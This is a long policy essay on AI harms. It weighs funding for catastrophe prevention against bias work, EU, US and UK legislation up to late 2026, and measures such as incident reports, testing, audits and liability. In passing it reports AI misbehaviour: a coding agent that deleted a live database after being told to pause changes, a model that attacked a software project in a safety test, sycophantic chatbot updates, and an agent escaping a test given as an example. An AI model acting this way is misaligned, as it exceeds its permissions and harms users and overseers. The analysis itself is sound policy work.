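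Money for preventing catastrophe has grown faster. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from July 2026, estimates that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, is more than doubling its donations this year and has the equivalent of about 70 staff working on AI safety. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, reported a running total of $89 million for reducing AI risk at the end of 2025 and $266 million by June, an increase of $177 million in about six months. Humanity AI's commitment, by comparison, averages $100 million a year. The comparison is rough because the digest's figures are often best guesses and sometimes count the same money twice, and the foundations behind Humanity AI may also fund similar work separately.

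Safety funding can grow faster without taking money from work on bias. The digest found that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big safety funders had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's rising prominence had brought in few new donors. Most of the growth thus comes from people who already cared about catastrophe, not from foundations that used to fund work on bias.

These sums also weaken the argument from neglectedness. Work to prevent an AI catastrophe receives far more money than it did in 2021, so an extra pound spent on it probably achieves less than people assumed in older arguments.

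The clearest case of an institution narrowing its attention is in Britain, where the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported criticism from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society.

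Kyle (2025), then the Technology Secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that his department was handling bias elsewhere, through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination and through work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI safely. The institute's chair also said the institute had focused on security from the start. On this account, the government divided the work between offices without abandoning any of it.

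That defence would be stronger if the letter had given budgets or staff numbers for the work on bias. *The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026) mentions that the department has since closed, so the arrangement now depends on whichever office inherited the work. It is also unclear whether fear of extinction caused the change. The letter mentions possible dangers from the models themselves, but most of it is about crime and national security, concerns a government could have without ever considering extinction.

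US legislators have spent much effort on present harms. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted more than 100 new AI laws across more than half the states by July. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* found that states had passed more laws on chatbots than on any other AI subject, with close to 100 bills in 34 states. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes a move towards separate bills for particular harms, with frontier models as one category among several. Bill counts are a crude measure of legislators' time, because one disputed bill on frontier models could take more hours than a dozen on chatbots.

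The evidence shows that one institution gave up a subject, but it shows no general decline in funding or legislation for present harms. It cannot show whether spending on them would have grown faster without the fear of catastrophe. A government therefore has no good reason to lower its estimate of a testing programme's benefits to allow for distraction from present harms. It should still count the loss to other public work when the programme hires specialists away from it, as it would for any programme.

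### What AI companies gain from talk of catastrophe

Mulgan argues that companies distract deliberately. To raise capital, technology leaders have to stress how much AI will transform the world, but the more transformative it is, the less plausible private control of it seems. Mulgan thinks they deal with this contradiction partly by issuing vague statements about existential risk, which fill the news and divert journalists and politicians from facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright. Meanwhile, about 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington, and the industry spent an estimated $40 million or more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in *Prospect* magazine, likewise calls extinction by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed.

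The lobbying figures show that companies try hard to influence regulation, but not why executives talk about extinction. Some powerful companies have played down that risk. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta employs nearly 90 federal lobbyists by Mulgan's count, about as many as Google's parent company, Alphabet. If talk of extinction were simply the industry's best defence against regulation, Meta would have had good reason to join in.

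Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects as clearly false three motives that critics attribute to companies for warning about advanced AI: to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract from nearer harms, or to obtain rules that only a few large companies could satisfy. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Other people have left AI companies to warn about the risk, and some gave up large sums. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

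This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear and that some of their leaders sincerely hold it. It is weaker evidence about how companies use the fear now, because a sincere belief can also be convenient. An executive who expects a catastrophe still chooses whether to discuss it in an interview about copyright. Mulgan also accuses companies of supporting regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, which they could do even if they believed their own warnings.

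A company's public positions rarely reveal its motive. According to Engine, OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill on frontier models after opposing similar ones, and described it as a way for a few large states to set a national standard. OpenAI may have come to want the safeguards, or it may have preferred one predictable rule to fifty different ones. Swoboda and colleagues argue that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened voters tend to want more of it.

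Internal documents could settle whether AI companies talk about extinction as a diversion, as they settled similar questions about tobacco companies. No comparable record shows an AI company planning to do this. Companies do lobby against rules they dislike, but the claim that they talk about catastrophe to avoid such rules is unproven, and it is probably wrong as a general explanation of why people worry about catastrophe.

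### Whether present harms crowd out catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi tested only whether discussion of existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. Attention to immediate harms could also distract from existential risk. A survey by people who want stronger action on AI risk suggests that the public is much more concerned about the nearer problems.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 people in the United States for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, with three messages for each of six themes. The researchers work at the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, two organisations concerned with AI's effects on society, and at a communications agency. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Unlike a rating scale, this method forces people to choose between messages.

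Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and came last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Much of the poor result for mental health came from one unpopular message.

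Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience, though their five-country survey did not test these explanations. Lack of concern doesn't seem to be the main problem, since they report that around 60% of people in various polls worry about losing control of AI, about the same as the 57% in their survey who worried about jobs.

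A compelling message may not lead to action. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but they seldom connected the danger to politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Stories about children may have more political effect. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

These results are somewhat at odds with Mollick's fear, because people found jobs, one of his main examples of a neglected subject, the most compelling theme. They are less reassuring for people who work on algorithmic bias, because inequality, the closest theme, was among the least compelling. Applicants whom hiring software wrongly rejects therefore cannot count on much more public pressure on their behalf than the possible victims of a future catastrophe can.

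Nobody has shown that concern about nearer harms reduces preparation for catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues expect it to help, because voters who become worried about jobs or children would demand measures against AI risk more generally. That is plausible if the result is a law that makes developers test their models before release and report incidents, but a law that only requires parental controls would not change a model's ability to attack a hospital network.

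## What governments have acted on first

Laws show a government's priorities more directly than surveys or funding totals do, because a legislature has to decide what duty to impose, when it starts and who will enforce it. But start dates can be misleading, since a rule may take effect early because it was easy to write, or late because the officials who would enforce it were not yet in place.

### Europe's sixteen-month delay

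The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses both concerns. It classes a system as "high-risk" if it serves a listed sensitive field, such as hiring, credit or education, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product. Companies that make such systems must, among other things, look for and correct biases likely to lead to discrimination. The Act also regulates general-purpose models, with the strictest rules for the largest, whose developers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

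The duties for hiring, credit and education were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and amended the start date to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. The rules had applied to developers since August 2025, and ComplexDiscovery reported after the final vote that the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, would still get its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026.

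The EU's stated reasons for the delay are practical, although the dates alone make it seem to have put preventing catastrophe ahead of preventing bias. According to the regulation, technical standards and national authorities were late, and keeping the original date would have risked a significant increase in costs. A company that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the law. Without them, every maker of hiring software would have to work out for itself how much bias testing is enough.

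Developers of general-purpose models had less need to wait because they can rely on a code of practice that the EU has assessed as adequate, and they answer to one office instead of authorities in 27 countries. The rules for these models were ready partly because they cover fewer companies. That would explain the dates even if the EU had not ranked the two kinds of harm.

The delay is also part of a much wider EU campaign to simplify laws, and fear of runaway AI is unlikely to have caused all of it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists ten "omnibus" simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects including agriculture, chemicals, defence and food safety.

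Critics of the simplification include European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, which called the Commission's original proposals a major rollback of digital protections. The law firm DLA Piper says the amendment neither suspends the Act nor deregulates AI wholesale, since every category of rule survives. That is accurate, but the critics' case is stronger than it would be if based on the sixteen-month delay alone, because of how the regulation treats products already on sale.

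A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. A vendor that starts selling a hiring model in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to new customers for years without meeting them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), however, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

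The exemption could even discourage companies from fixing biased models. A vendor that redesigns one may become subject to the full set of duties, while a competitor that leaves its own alone does not. This depends largely on whether regulators count retraining a model to reduce bias as a significant change. For a government worried about lasting design choices, the exemption matters more than the delay because it rewards companies for keeping old designs.

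Other parts of the same regulation do address design. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned the sale of AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers purpose-built "nudifier" apps, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards the regulation suggests are all design choices: refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and cleaner training data. The ban took effect less than five months after the EU adopted it.

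Missing data on race limited what researchers could learn from the pymetrics hiring records. The regulation also allows more companies, including those that use AI systems as well as those that make them, to process sensitive data such as race when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Makers of hiring software can therefore use such data to look for bias more than a year before they are required to check for it.

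The AI Office also gained sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Chatbots will often fit that description, and in those cases the office that examines the underlying model for dangerous capabilities will also supervise how the chatbot treats its users.

### Colorado swaps prevention for notice

Colorado's landmark 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination required companies to take steps to prevent it when they used AI for important decisions about people. Businesses objected to the law's broad duties to manage risks and assess each system's impact, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM.

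The law never took effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, about two months before the law's start date. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the state's attorney general had also confirmed he would not enforce it that summer while a replacement was pending.

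Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for the state's 2024 AI law on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad bipartisan support for it. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

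The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. An employer that uses such software in hiring, for example, has to give notice that it does so. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can then ask for the software's name and developer, correct false personal data and request a review by a person.

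Under the law, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and consider the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the software's output. This addresses the EU rights agency's complaint that human overseers often trust a system too much. But employers must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which leaves them room to refuse.

Colorado dropped the duty to look for patterns in results. Researchers found the racial gaps in pymetrics' recommendations only by comparing thousands of results. No one could detect such a gap from a single rejection letter, however clearly written. The bill requires developers to tell customers about a product's known limitations and risks, but not to test for unknown ones.

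Discrimination remains illegal. Under the bill, using automated software is no defence, and courts can divide the blame between the developer and the company that used the product. The bill also voids contract terms that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, and Holland & Knight (2026) says companies should review their AI contracts immediately because of this change. Both parties therefore have a financial reason to test for bias. The strength of that reason depends on how often rejected applicants sue, and most will not know they have a case.

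Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review rules, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the office can act. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work, assuming it needs 0.4 of an extra full-time post. The law applies for only the second half of that year, so the figure may rise. Even so, it is very little for supervising the employers, lenders and schools across the state that use such software.

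### What the states passed instead

Colorado's retreat was part of a national pattern. According to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, state lawmakers had dropped several broad bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias. Governors had vetoed or otherwise stopped those bills as too burdensome, and lawmakers then proposed narrower ones.

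Chatbots became the most common subject of these laws. Both Republican-led and Democratic-led states now restrict how chatbots may interact with people, especially children. An early example, California's SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children at least every three hours to take a break.

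Such laws regulate design, but they don't cover much of what researchers have measured. A chatbot could comply fully with SB 243 and still tell every user that they were right in a recent quarrel. Legislators have acted on harms that grieving parents can describe to a committee, while the slower effects of flattery or instant answers have no comparable witnesses.

California and New York also passed laws in 2025 on catastrophic risk. The laws require developers of large advanced models to have plans to prevent their systems from causing a disaster such as a biological attack, a power outage or a large-scale hack. By June 2026 the Illinois legislature had passed a similar bill almost unanimously and sent it to the governor. The bill would also require an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their plans. This would be a real improvement on trusting developers' word, but a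 developer could still pass the audit by following a weak plan.

### Washington against the states

The federal government has focused much of its effort on AI law on limiting the states. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". It also told the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws, and threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that the order affected California most, because the state had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other.

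The order named only one state law, Colorado's, and argued that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently. The White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. The administration therefore accepted design rules that protect children but objected to those on bias.

By June 2026, the Associated Press had found no sign that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under the order. States had introduced more AI bills than the year before, some of them from Republicans. The threat may have weakened support for Colorado's old law, but it didn't stop states from legislating.

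An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the draft. One safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and prominent members of both parties attacked it.

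The draft, the Great American AI Act, also dealt with AI literacy, the workforce and cybersecurity. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum judged that the provisions on frontier models mattered most for many companies. Obernolte and Trahan then turned those provisions into a separate bill, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced it on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

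Senators were discussing a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on the draft, which would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published the text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which ones.

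Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led the talks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Trump's continued opposition to regulation was a further obstacle, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

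In November, the executive branch acted against people who misuse AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that a new group will coordinate the department's AI-related prosecutions and civil suits, and will also handle its dealings with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body. Prosecutors can punish someone who uses a model for a cyberattack, but that doesn't require the developer to test the model first. In early December, the frontier bills were still proposals, and Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January.

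### Britain's change of remit

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI institute the AI Security Institute and removed bias from its remit. In the same announcement, it created a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Such images are a present harm, and a model's refusals and filters affect how easily people can produce them. The institute therefore kept some work on current systems but dropped its work on unfair treatment. The government made these changes without passing a law or putting any new duty on companies.

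### Did frontier rules push design rules aside?

The table sorts the main acts and proposals by the harm they address and the duty they impose.

| Act or proposal | Harm addressed | Duty imposed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Discrimination, unsafe products | Find and correct bias, manage risks | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU rules for the largest general-purpose models | Large-scale harm | Assess and reduce risks | In force |
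| EU bans on sexual images | Abuse of women and children | Keep such systems off the market unless safeguards are adequate | In force since 2 December |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Unfair automated decisions | Notice, explanation, human review | Starts in January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Harm to chatbot users, especially children | Suicide procedure, break reminders | In force |
| California and New York frontier laws | Catastrophe | Plans to prevent it | Enacted in 2025; California's is in force |
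| Illinois frontier bill | Catastrophe | Plans and an independent audit | Reached the governor by June |
| US Senate draft | Catastrophe | Duty of care; government can block release | Talks stalled in September |
| UK institute's new remit | Cyberattacks, weapons, crime | None on companies | In effect since February 2025 |

Concern about catastrophe does not seem to have displaced design rules in most of these cases. If it had, places that dropped duties on bias should have adopted duties on frontier AI instead, but Colorado's bill contains no rules on catastrophic risk. The EU adopted both kinds of duty together in 2024 and did not mention one in its stated reasons for delaying the other. Britain fits the displacement theory best, though its government spoke mostly of crime and national security.

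The theory also predicts that design rules in general would lose ground, but only broad duties to prevent discrimination across many sectors stalled. Rules about children and sexual images advanced quickly, in the EU and in US states run by either party.

Cost explains much of this. Reuters named only three US companies with models advanced enough to fall under the Senate draft, so a frontier rule directly affects few businesses. A duty to prevent discrimination in hiring applies to every employer that uses hiring software, and many of them are small. The Digital Omnibus gives relief to companies with up to 749 employees, which suggests that smaller firms' costs were an important concern in drafting it.

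Rules for frontier AI have also failed when compliance looked expensive. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. SB 53, which passed a year later, mainly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Colorado made a similar change to its rules on AI bias, replacing a duty to prevent harm with a duty to disclose. Lawmakers in both states seem to have been willing to require disclosure but reluctant to hold companies responsible for harm.

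Pressure from industry probably contributed to that shift. In Colorado, businesses complained about the old law's duties and xAI sued. But the executive order, the lawsuit and the complaints all favored the same outcome and came within a few months of each other, so it is impossible to tell from the record which was decisive. Lobbying by AI developers also does not explain well why frontier duties survived, since those duties fall on the richest developers.

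Party politics best explains what happened in Washington. Republicans and Democrats can both support protecting children or preventing a biological attack, but the Trump administration regards rules against algorithmic discrimination as a threat to accurate answers. Party politics explains less about Colorado, where a Democratic governor signed the weaker law with support from both parties, and it doesn't explain the EU's missing standards.

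The two concerns visibly competed for the same committee's time in only one case, and child safety took priority over catastrophic risk. Senator Cruz had scheduled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. This is a single decision, and his stated reason may not be the whole reason, but it is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

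Frontier rules could still displace design rules through federal preemption, which would override state laws rather than draw attention away from them. Congress might accept such an override in exchange for safeguards against catastrophe. The effect on design rules would depend on the law's wording. A ban on state rules about AI "development" could strike down Colorado's requirement that a developer document its software's limitations, but might spare the requirement that an employer explain a rejection, since that concerns how the employer uses the software. If Congress replaced all state AI laws with frontier duties alone, it would also remove most of the chatbot rules that states have passed since 2025.

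## Choosing measures and deciding their order

Compliance costs, party politics and the readiness of regulators have shaped today's laws more than any ranking of harms. A legislature that tried to rank the harms first would soon find that it lacked usable numbers. In the hypothetical comparison of a safer chatbot default with frontier testing, the evidence could not show which would save more lives. The legislature still has to decide which bill to debate first, but it can do so with rougher judgements than the formula needs, such as whether a harm is spreading now and whether anyone could undo it.

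### A grid for rough judgements

The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 arranges those judgements on a grid. One axis is urgency, which depends on how often the harm already happens, how fast similar harms can spread, and how much time remains to intervene. A harm that has never happened can therefore be urgent if little time remains to prevent it. The other is potential consequences, which depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last, and whether anyone could reverse it.

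| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority | What the response involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local | Rapid response | Incident reports, coordination between platforms, warnings and remedies for those affected |
| Low | Widespread, building up gradually | Long-term monitoring | Tracking effects on different groups and occupations, adjusting training and teaching |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, limits or delays, means of human takeover and rollback |
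| Low | Local and easy to correct | Routine management | Quality checks, human review, user feedback |

Risks of the same kind can fall in different rows. An AI-assisted theft from one firm calls for a rapid response, while a model that could disable hospitals across a country calls for safeguards before anyone deploys it. Risks also move between rows as capabilities spread or safeguards improve, so the report recommends that governments review their priorities regularly.

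The grid is useful for matching a response to a problem. A complaints line, for example, can help victims of fraud but would be useless against a dangerous model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

The grid is less useful for ranking risks. A risk that is higher than another on one axis and at least equal on the other should clearly come first, which settles five of the six possible pairs of cells. The sixth pair is an urgent local harm, such as fraud with cloned voices, and a slow, widespread one, such as pupils losing the ability to work unaided, and the grid doesn't show which should come first. The second row is also based on the assumption that serious but distant harms build up gradually. A sudden catastrophe 20 years away would fall in the same row, but tracking effects on different occupations would not help prevent it.

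The grid also doesn't show how to divide a budget between cells. Suppose a ministry has £20 million to spend on voice fraud and pupils' learning. Under the grid, the response to voice fraud is coordination between platforms and the response to problems with learning is monitoring, but a split of £15 million and £5 million would fit the grid as well as the reverse. The experts set no numerical thresholds, and neither axis includes a measure's cost or how much harm it would remove. A problem that nobody knows how to reduce can therefore be in the same cell as one that a cheap fix would halve.

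A government can avoid some of these choices by picking measures that address both the design of current systems and the risks of advanced AI. Five such measures come up repeatedly, though each has to be designed somewhat differently for each purpose.

### Incident reports and tests before release

A duty to report incidents would make companies tell a regulator when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does. The regulator could learn about problems with current design, such as a chatbot that keeps giving the wrong voting deadline or responds badly to users in distress, and about problems with advanced capabilities, such as an agent that has escaped from a test. In the California report on frontier AI, Bommasani and colleagues argue that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious failure. They add that existing regulators could often act on the reports without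 new powers over AI, which would make the measure fairly cheap.

There is some evidence that companies learn from incidents. In July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database even though the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. According to the World Internet Conference report, the platform quickly added safeguards, including separating development databases from live ones. But the case became public without any legal duty to report it, so it doesn't show how many more repairs such a duty would produce.

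The two versions would have to define an incident differently. When biased software rejects a job applicant, the rejection looks ordinary, so no one involved has an event to report. The regulator would instead need regular statistics from the employer or vendor, and could publish most of them. A frontier incident is usually a single event that needs attention within hours, and publishing a full account might teach other people how to repeat an attack.

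Public counts of incidents don't fill either gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks AI incidents and hazards reported in the news. It recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly rate in 2026 was about 50% higher than the year before, but some of the increase may come from journalists' growing interest, since the count depends on press coverage. Such a count will also rarely include a bias that appears only when thousands of applications are compared.

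Testing before release can also serve both purposes, though usually not with the same test. To measure a dangerous capability, evaluators try to find the most a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off. To measure sycophancy or bias, they need to test the product as ordinary users will use it, with its standing instructions and filters in place. An employer that deploys a hiring tool also needs to test it, because the model's developer doesn't know who will apply or what score the employer will require.

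Such tests have a mixed record. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that they can detect a rise in hacking ability within months. But OpenAI's standard tests missed the sycophancy of its April 2025 update, and the company set aside the doubts of testers who had noticed something wrong. A duty to test will achieve little unless it covers the right behaviour and gives someone the power to stop the release. Such power is less common than testing. Of the 24 countries that the conference's experts assessed, somewhat under 40% had fairly stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits, but only about a fifth had them for restricting a system's permissions or deployment.

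### Specifications and audits

A behaviour specification sets out how a developer wants its model to act, such as when it should refuse a request or how it should respond to a user who is wrong. If the developer has to publish it, users can tell whether a chatbot flatters them by design or by mistake. Outsiders can also look for missing rules. In MacAskill and Davidson's scenario, the general exploited the lack of a ban on creating lawless systems.

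The rules need to be precise enough for a tester to tell when a model breaks them. "Be honest" is hard to test, while "do not take sides in a quarrel after hearing one account" suggests an obvious experiment. A developer can publish everything about ordinary defaults, but it would have to keep some details about dangerous capabilities confidential, such as the signals its filters use to recognise an attack, because attackers would read them too.

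Nobody has shown that publishing a specification makes a model behave better. The model that attacked a real software project in the AI Security Institute's test often described such an attack as harmful when asked, so a model that states the rules correctly may still break them. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers adopt "model cards" and "system cards", which describe a model's intended uses and limitations, unevenly, and that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. A legal duty could make publication more consistent, though some companies would probably publish vague documents to meet it.

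Independent audits have better evidence behind them, at least as a way of finding problems. At pymetrics, outside researchers found racial gaps in individual positions that did not show in the company's overall figures. METR's review of Anthropic found weaknesses in the company's argument that its models posed little risk. Both audits depended on unusual access to private records. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers, who may otherwise risk a lawsuit or their job for exposing a fault in a product.

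Bias audits have a statistical difficulty that frontier audits don't share. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio exactly at the four-fifths limit in US guidelines. An auditor needs about 390 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Many employers will never have that many applicants for one position, so their tools could pass an audit because there was too little data. Auditing the vendor across many employers would help if the auditor still looks for positions where the results differ from the average.

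A frontier auditor may have only one model to examine and few agreed criteria for judging it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most risk management standards for AI were written for narrow systems, and emerging methods for frontier models sometimes conflict with established practice in other industries. The auditor may also see security secrets that the public can't, so the public must trust a conclusion it can't check. Checking whether a company followed its own safety plan is easier, but provides little evidence of whether the plan was good.

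### Why liability is weak at both ends

Liability makes a company pay for harm after the event, which gives it a reason to prevent the harm in whatever way is cheapest. Its strength depends on how much the company expects to pay if the harm occurs:

Expected payment = q × min(D, A)

Here q is the probability that a court makes the company pay, D is the damage, A is the most the company could pay, and min(D, A) is the smaller of D and A.

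For biased software, the problem is that q is low. Suppose a tool costs 10,000 applicants $5,000 each, or $50 million in total, and only 1% of them discover the harm and win in court. The company pays $500,000, so it saves money by skipping a $2 million audit that would have prevented the harm. A regulator can raise q by suing on behalf of everyone affected, or by requiring the notices and records that applicants need to sue on their own.

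A developer's assets are too small to cover the damage from a catastrophe. If each life is valued at $7 million, a disaster that kills a million people does $7 trillion of damage. A developer worth $500 billion could pay at most a fourteenth of that, even if a court was certain to rule against it. Compulsory insurance would somewhat raise the amount available, and insurers might insist on better safeguards, but no insurer could cover the full sum. Legislators who want to prevent the largest disasters therefore have to rely mostly on duties that apply before a system is released.

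Courts also need to know whom to hold responsible when one company develops a model, another adapts it and a third puts it to use. About a quarter of the countries in the World Internet Conference assessment had fairly stable rules on this. The pending suits against OpenAI by several US states may produce the first good evidence of whether liability changes what a frontier developer does. Tobacco litigation exposed companies' internal research, but only after decades of deaths from smoking.

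### Backing the same bill for different reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed a way for people with near-term and long-term concerns to support the same policies without settling their dispute. They borrowed legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a decision while disagreeing about the principles behind it. For example, some people can support protecting an endangered species because they think nature has value in itself, and others because they hope to find new medicines.

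Stix and Maas suggested that researchers could cooperate in this way on selected AI policies that benefit both groups, while keeping their own views. A legislator who fears extinction and one who cares about discrimination could both vote for a duty to report incidents without accepting each other's probabilities or moral priorities. This is less demanding than earlier appeals for reconciliation, which aimed to get each side to share some of the other's concerns.

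Such an agreement is likely to break down when the legislators reach the details, such as which companies the duty covers. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would cover frontier developers but miss most vendors of hiring software. A threshold based on the number of people affected would cover the large vendors but could miss a dangerous new model with few users. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold to fit the policy's goal. That is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow here because the legislators agreed on the policy without agreeing on its goal.

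The disagreement can also return after the vote. A regulator with ten investigators and 1,000 reports must choose which reports to read first, and the law may give no guidance because its supporters wanted different things. New evidence could remove one group's reason for supporting the duty. One party may consider the law a complete solution while the other considers it a first step. Drafters can reduce these problems by writing separate definitions for the two kinds of incident, reserving some staff for each, and setting a date to review the law. These additions make the bill longer, and supporters will have to have some of the postponed argument before the vote.

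### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus on preparing society for whichever dangers arrive rather than on ranking them. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm, keep essential services working and recover. Making models behave as intended is only one part of the "broad portfolio of defenses" they favour.

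Kapoor and colleagues describe their position as taking seriously both AI's power to transform society and the human and organisational obstacles that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only AI's power seriously, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the growth of capabilities as the main defence. People who take only the obstacles seriously tend to protect existing professions and rules from disruption.

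In their medical example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient, whereas an enthusiast may ignore the trials and a sceptic may only point them out. They likewise see institutions in general as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. The position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

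Resilience appeals to both sides of the ranking dispute because it often helps whatever the cause of the harm. A hospital that can treat patients without its AI system is better off whether an attacker disables the system or it starts making mistakes. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard it. In finance, the Financial Stability Board found in 2025 that a few suppliers provide most of the specialised chips, cloud services and trained models behind generative AI. One supplier's failure could therefore affect many banks at once, whether or not an attack caused it.

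Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, restricting access will at best gain time, which governments need to use to prepare. The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 support the case for preparing, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

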